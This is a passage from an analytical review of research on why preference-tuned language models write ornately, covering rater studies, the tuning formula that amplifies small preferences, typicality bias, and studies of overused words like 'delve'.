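The comprehension check needs its own group as well, and each person in it should read only one version. Someone who has read in the plain version that exercise helps maintain a healthy blood pressure can work out what "hemodynamic homeostasis" means, so showing both versions would hide how much harder the formal one is to understand. The questions should ask readers to use the information, for example to decide what a particular patient should do, because people can often answer a factual question by finding the same phrase in the text. If raters preferred the formal version but its readers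 made worse decisions, training on those preferences would make the model's responses less useful, even though raters liked them more.

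## If raters favour familiar wording, why do tuned models write elaborately?

Familiar wording isn't always plain, which partly explains why tuned models write elaborately. "Plays a crucial role in" is wordier than "matters to", but people who read reports can predict how the phrase will end. Preference tuning can also turn a tiny preference among raters into a strong habit in the model, even if raters were rewarding something else that came with the wording. It is less clear why models use particular words, such as "delve", so often. The best experiment on whether raters prefer such words found only a small preference, which may be due to chance.

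Most of the evidence suggests that tuning makes models write more elaborately, yet raters disliked heavy jargon when Bharadwaj and colleagues tested it directly. Training on choices like those should make a model's writing plainer.

### The style of tuned models

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each text in a collection of academic articles, news, fiction, speech, blogs and scripts. They gave the first chunk to six language models and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared each continuation with the human author's second chunk, using the 8,290 texts that all six models had continued properly.

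| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate, compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | "*Leaning on his agility*, he dances around the ring" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clauses as subjects | "*That she won* surprised us" | 2.6 times |
| Nouns made from verbs or adjectives | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
| Phrases joined by "and" | "a *bright and airy* room" | 1.9 times |
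| Passives that don't name who acted | "The window was broken" | About half |

Apart from the passives, these features are typical of dense, noun-heavy prose. The models used them even when they were continuing informal speech.

Two of the six models were base versions of Llama 3, trained to predict the next word but not trained further as assistants. They used most of the features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions of Llama 3 departed from those rates in the same direction as GPT-4o. The larger models generally had the same quirks as the smaller ones. The style therefore seems to come mostly from the later stages of training.

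Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, "tapestry" 155 times as often and "intricate" 119 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its continuations. Many of these words would be normal in a novel, but the models also used them in news and academic writing.

Tuned models also make other people's writing more formal. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revised human essays, and the revisions had 57% to 90% more adjectives and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns than the originals. Limiting the models to minimal edits made only a modest difference.

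The evidence on sentence structure is less consistent. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models seem to write scientific text with more complex syntax, whereas Lin and colleagues found that the sentence structure of scientific abstracts became simpler in 2024. But Lin and colleagues looked at all published abstracts, including many that people wrote without a model.

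### How a small preference grows

Preference tuning pushes a model towards responses with a high reward, but developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The symbol β (beta) stands for the strength of this penalty. If training finds the best possible balance between the two, the result is:

tuned probability of a response = original probability × exp(*r* / β) / *Z*

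Here *r* is the reward and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Z* is the same for every response to a given request, so it cancels out when we compare two styles:

tuned odds of style A over style B = original odds × exp(reward difference / β)

Suppose that raters choose the more formal of two otherwise equal responses 55% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward difference of 0.20. If β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of formal wording by exp(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7.4. A model that wrote formally half the time before tuning would do so about 88% of the time afterwards (7.4 / 8.4).

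The table shows how often such a model would write formally with other preferences and penalties.

| Raters choose the formal version | Reward difference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 45% | 40% | 12% | 2% |
| 52.4% | 0.10 | 52% | 55% | 72% | 87% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

When β is 1, the model writes formally exactly as often as raters choose formal wording. A smaller β weakens the penalty, and the model exaggerates their preference. The formula has no bias towards elaborate wording, because the sign of the reward difference determines which style the model uses more. If raters lean slightly towards plain wording, as in the first row, tuning makes the model much plainer.

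How often a tuned model writes ornately also depends on how often the original model did. If the original used an ornate style 1% of the time, multiplying the odds of that style by 7.4 would raise that to about 7%.

These figures hold if training reaches the theoretical optimum, the two styles don't differ in anything else that affects the reward, and the reward correctly reflects raters' preferences. Real training can stop well short of the optimum, which would make the change smaller.

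The assumption about the reward is probably the most important, because a reward model can get raters' preferences wrong. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured jargon far more often than people did. If a reward model hasn't learned raters' dislike of jargon, tuning can't amplify it.

The training data may explain why the reward models hadn't learned that raters favour familiar wording. In ordinary pairs, raters chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time, perhaps because of its content. If a reward model attributed that whole advantage to the jargon, tuning with a β of 0.1 would raise the share of responses with jargon from 50% to about 86%. The tuned model would then use more jargon, even though raters prefer plain words when the content is the same.

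### Typical text isn't always plain

Another explanation is that raters like text that seems typical. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the reward for a response has two main parts:

reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the original model)

The full equation has a third term, but it is the same for every response to a given request, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If α is above zero, raters favour the more predictable of two equally useful responses. Zhang and colleagues base this idea on research into processing fluency and on evidence that people come to like things they have seen before.

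They tested it on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same request with equal correctness ratings, the response that was more predictable to a base model was usually rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A response that was more typical than the other by one standard deviation of the differences had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

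In four other datasets, the preferred response was the more predictable one about 54% to 62% of the time. But GPT-4 made the choices in one of those datasets, and another mixed different kinds of annotation, so not all of this is evidence about people. Equally correct answers in the HelpSteer pairs can also differ in usefulness, since a clear, well-organised answer may be both more predictable and more helpful than a rambling one.

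With Zhang and colleagues' reward, the tuning formula raises the original model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which is 6.7 when α is 0.57 and β is 0.1. If the original model gave two equally useful responses in a ratio of 60 to 40, the tuned model would give them in a ratio of about 94 to 6.

That calculation exaggerates the effect for all but the shortest responses. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the *average* log-probability per token, but the formula uses the *total* for the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, the exponent should be 1 + 0.57 / (0.1 × 100), or about 1.06, and the 60:40 split becomes roughly 61:39. Tuning could still matter when responses differ more in typicality. With a gap of 0.2 in average log-probability, it would roughly triple the more typical response's original odds.

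Models sometimes give a narrow range of responses, which researchers call "mode collapse". When Zhang and colleagues asked five times for a joke about cars, they got the same joke each time. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some datasets, are more varied than the human text they should match.

Even if raters like typical text, tuning won't necessarily make a model's writing plainer. A base model's probabilities measure how expected a response is in its context, and in a formal context long words can be the expected ones. The phrase "It is important to note that" is predictable, although a writer could nearly always delete it. A sentence can also be plain but unexpected, such as "The goat ate my passport."

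Recent models seem to write prose that is both elaborate and predictable. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that tuned models from 2025 wrote news text with longer sentences than journalists or older models, but with less varied vocabulary, and that the text was easier to parse. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that models were more predictable than professionals in fiction and other creative writing, and that tuning usually widened the gap.

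However, a preference for typical text is a poor explanation for overused words. If the original model would usually write "explore" and only occasionally "delve into", favouring typical text should make "delve" rarer still. Reinhart and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 3 chose words much more like people do than the tuned versions did, so something else probably made the rare words more common. Typicality could still explain some overuse, because a word can be rare in general but likely in a particular phrase, such as "tapestry" after "a rich", and a model that keeps using the phrase will overuse the word.

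### "Delve" and human feedback

Between 2020 and early 2024, the use of "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 per million words in the abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including "delves", "intricate" and "underscores", whose use had risen sharply without an obvious explanation. ChatGPT used these words more often in the abstracts it wrote than scientists did in theirs.

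Juzek and Ward then looked for the cause. The words were far more common in ChatGPT's output than in news, Wikipedia or scientific papers, which suggests that the model didn't simply copy their frequency from its training text. Some people had suggested that raters in countries such as Nigeria passed on words common in their own English. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in samples of different national varieties, but the samples were too small to rule it out. Most had only about a million words, and before ChatGPT, "delve" appeared less than once per million words even in scientific abstracts.

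A comparison of two versions of Llama 2 suggests that the later stages of training contribute to elaborate wording. Abstracts by scientists and by ChatGPT were about equally predictable to the base version, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the tuned version. Any feature of ChatGPT's style could have caused this difference, not just the words it uses unusually often.

Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India to test raters' tastes directly. Participants chose between two abstracts that ChatGPT had written for the same paper, one with at least three of the overused words and one with none. After exclusions, 607 choices remained. Participants chose the abstracts without the words slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .17).

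The result seemed to depend on the word "delve". In half of the 30 pairs, the version with overused words had "delve" in its first sentence, and participants chose the other version about 58% of the time (p = .02). In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with overused words about 52% of the time, which could easily be chance (p = .65). The researchers split the pairs this way only after noticing how many abstracts began with "delve" in the first sentence, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

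The researchers suspect that participants had already heard that "delve" was a sign of AI writing. The abstracts may also have been worse in other ways, because the researchers made ChatGPT insert words chosen at random. For example, adding "surpasses" will probably spoil the abstract of a paper that doesn't claim to outperform anything. Oppenheimer's thesaurus rule had the same weakness.

Their next study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), avoided most of these problems. They had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue about 9,850 abstracts, and listed the words that the tuned version used more. "Nuanced" rose most, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. The base version used the word only about once, so the exact ratio means little, but a rise to more than 100 uses is hard to dismiss.

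The tuned model then wrote up to 500 versions of each of 50 new abstracts, with no special instructions about vocabulary. Juzek and Ward threw out versions containing "delve" or the other words from their first list. They scored each remaining version by how many words typical of the tuned model it contained, and picked 30 pairs in which the two versions had similar lengths but very different scores. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries.

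After Juzek and Ward excluded careless participants, 213 people and 4,039 choices remained. Participants chose the version with more of the words the tuned model overuses 52.4% of the time, which Juzek and Ward report as highly significant (p < .01). They conclude that human feedback could be a primary source of the overuse.

The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests, because the main test treated all 4,039 choices as independent, although they came from only 213 people and 30 pairs of texts. A second analysis accounted for this, but its reported p-value is for a test of whether the average differs from zero, not from 50%. Testing against 50%, with the standard error implied by that analysis, gives a p-value of about .13 and a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 55%. The preference may well be real, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

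If raters did choose these words 52.4% of the time, tuning with a β of 0.1 would turn an even split into about 72%. That is enough for a noticeable habit but not for an 80-fold increase. By the same formula, raters would have to choose responses containing "nuanced" about 61% of the time for its use to rise that much. But when the versions with more of the model's favourite words contained "nuanced", participants chose them 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% otherwise. A much smaller β could make up some of the difference for other words, but it can't explain the overuse of "nuanced", because participants tended to choose against it.

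### Ratings of model fiction

We can learn more about ornate wording from readers' choices between pieces of fiction, because vocabulary matters more in a novel than in an answer about blood pressure. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from top US creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the human and model passages without knowing which was which.

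For 30 of the authors, the researchers also trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the model's passage as better written. The first row is calculated from the reported odds ratios.

| | Expert writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Models given instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| ChatGPT after training on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

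Experts strongly disliked the ordinary models' prose, while general readers slightly preferred it. But general readers hardly agreed with each other, so the 57% is an average of very mixed tastes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 for writing quality and the experts scored 0.41. Even so, a developer who trained on general readers' choices with a β of 0.1 could turn an even split between the two kinds of prose into about 95% of the kind those readers slightly preferred.

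The two groups gave different reasons for their choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the explanations of 28 experts and 131 lay readers who judged passages from the same kind of contest. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that a passage was easier to follow. Experts wrote more about narrative voice, imagery and syntax. (The two papers have the same design and probably share much of their data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.)

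General readers may therefore have liked the models' prose because it was easy to read, not because it was ornate. A cliché can be ornate and still easy to read. "A silent river of tears" is figurative and unnecessary, but readers have seen similar phrases before and don't need to work out what it means. Experts were less likely to choose passages that a detection program classed as obviously machine-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that features of style, especially the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of this effect.

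Tuned models' poems can be both ornate and repetitive. Zhang and colleagues asked a model more than once for a poem that began with a question about grief. Two of the poems continued with "The tears fall hot and slow" and then compared the tears to a silent river. Even if that line wasn't already a cliché, it becomes one when a model writes it for thousands of people.

Retraining ChatGPT on an author's books made its prose more popular and harder to identify as machine-written. An AI-text detector flagged 97% of the passages from ordinary models but only 3% of those from the retrained ChatGPT. So ChatGPT's usual style wasn't the best it could do. But the training may have improved much besides the wording, including the choice of detail and the handling of character.

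None of these comparisons isolates the effect of ornate wording. To do that, researchers would have to show readers a plain and an ornate version of the same scene. The passages were also short imitations of famous authors, so the results may not apply to a whole novel, to poetry or to someone writing in their own voice.

### Weighing the explanations

The evidence that raters like elaborate words is mixed. Raters slightly preferred a formal tone in some datasets, but they disliked heavy jargon, and there is only weak evidence that they prefer words typical of tuned models, such as "tapestry". They may like a moderately formal tone without liking those words.

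Jargon plausibly appears alongside useful content, which could also explain the 0.53 correlation between complexity and quality in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. This explanation is less plausible for "delve", which adds no information. At most, the word might be more common in long, thorough answers, and a reward model could learn to associate it with them.

Juzek and Ward suggest that rushed raters may do something similar, judging quality by certain words because this is quicker than checking the content. Such raters could then reward wording that careful readers would reject. This may not show up in an online study that pays fairly and removes people who answer too quickly.

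Other training data could also be responsible. Before preference tuning, developers often train a model on example responses. If those responses were dense and formal, the model would learn that style even if no rater preferred it. Comparing a base model with its tuned version doesn't show which stage changed its style. Juzek and Ward argue that none of the other differences between the two Llama versions is known to cause word overuse, but there has been little research on this. Reinhart and colleagues say they can't determine the cause because companies don't publish the details of their tuning.

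Readers' tastes have probably also changed. "Delve" may have seemed mildly sophisticated in 2022 but a sign of AI writing by 2024. This change can't explain why models began to overuse the word, but it could explain why people now dislike wording that earlier raters rewarded. It also makes the original preference hard to study, because most new participants will know how ChatGPT writes.

A developer could count words like "delve" and "nuanced" after each stage of training to see when their use rises. Researchers could also look at choices that raters made before ChatGPT came out, when they couldn't have associated "delve" with it. OpenAI's 2020 dataset of preferences between summaries is one example, but it would be useful only if enough of the summaries contained these words.
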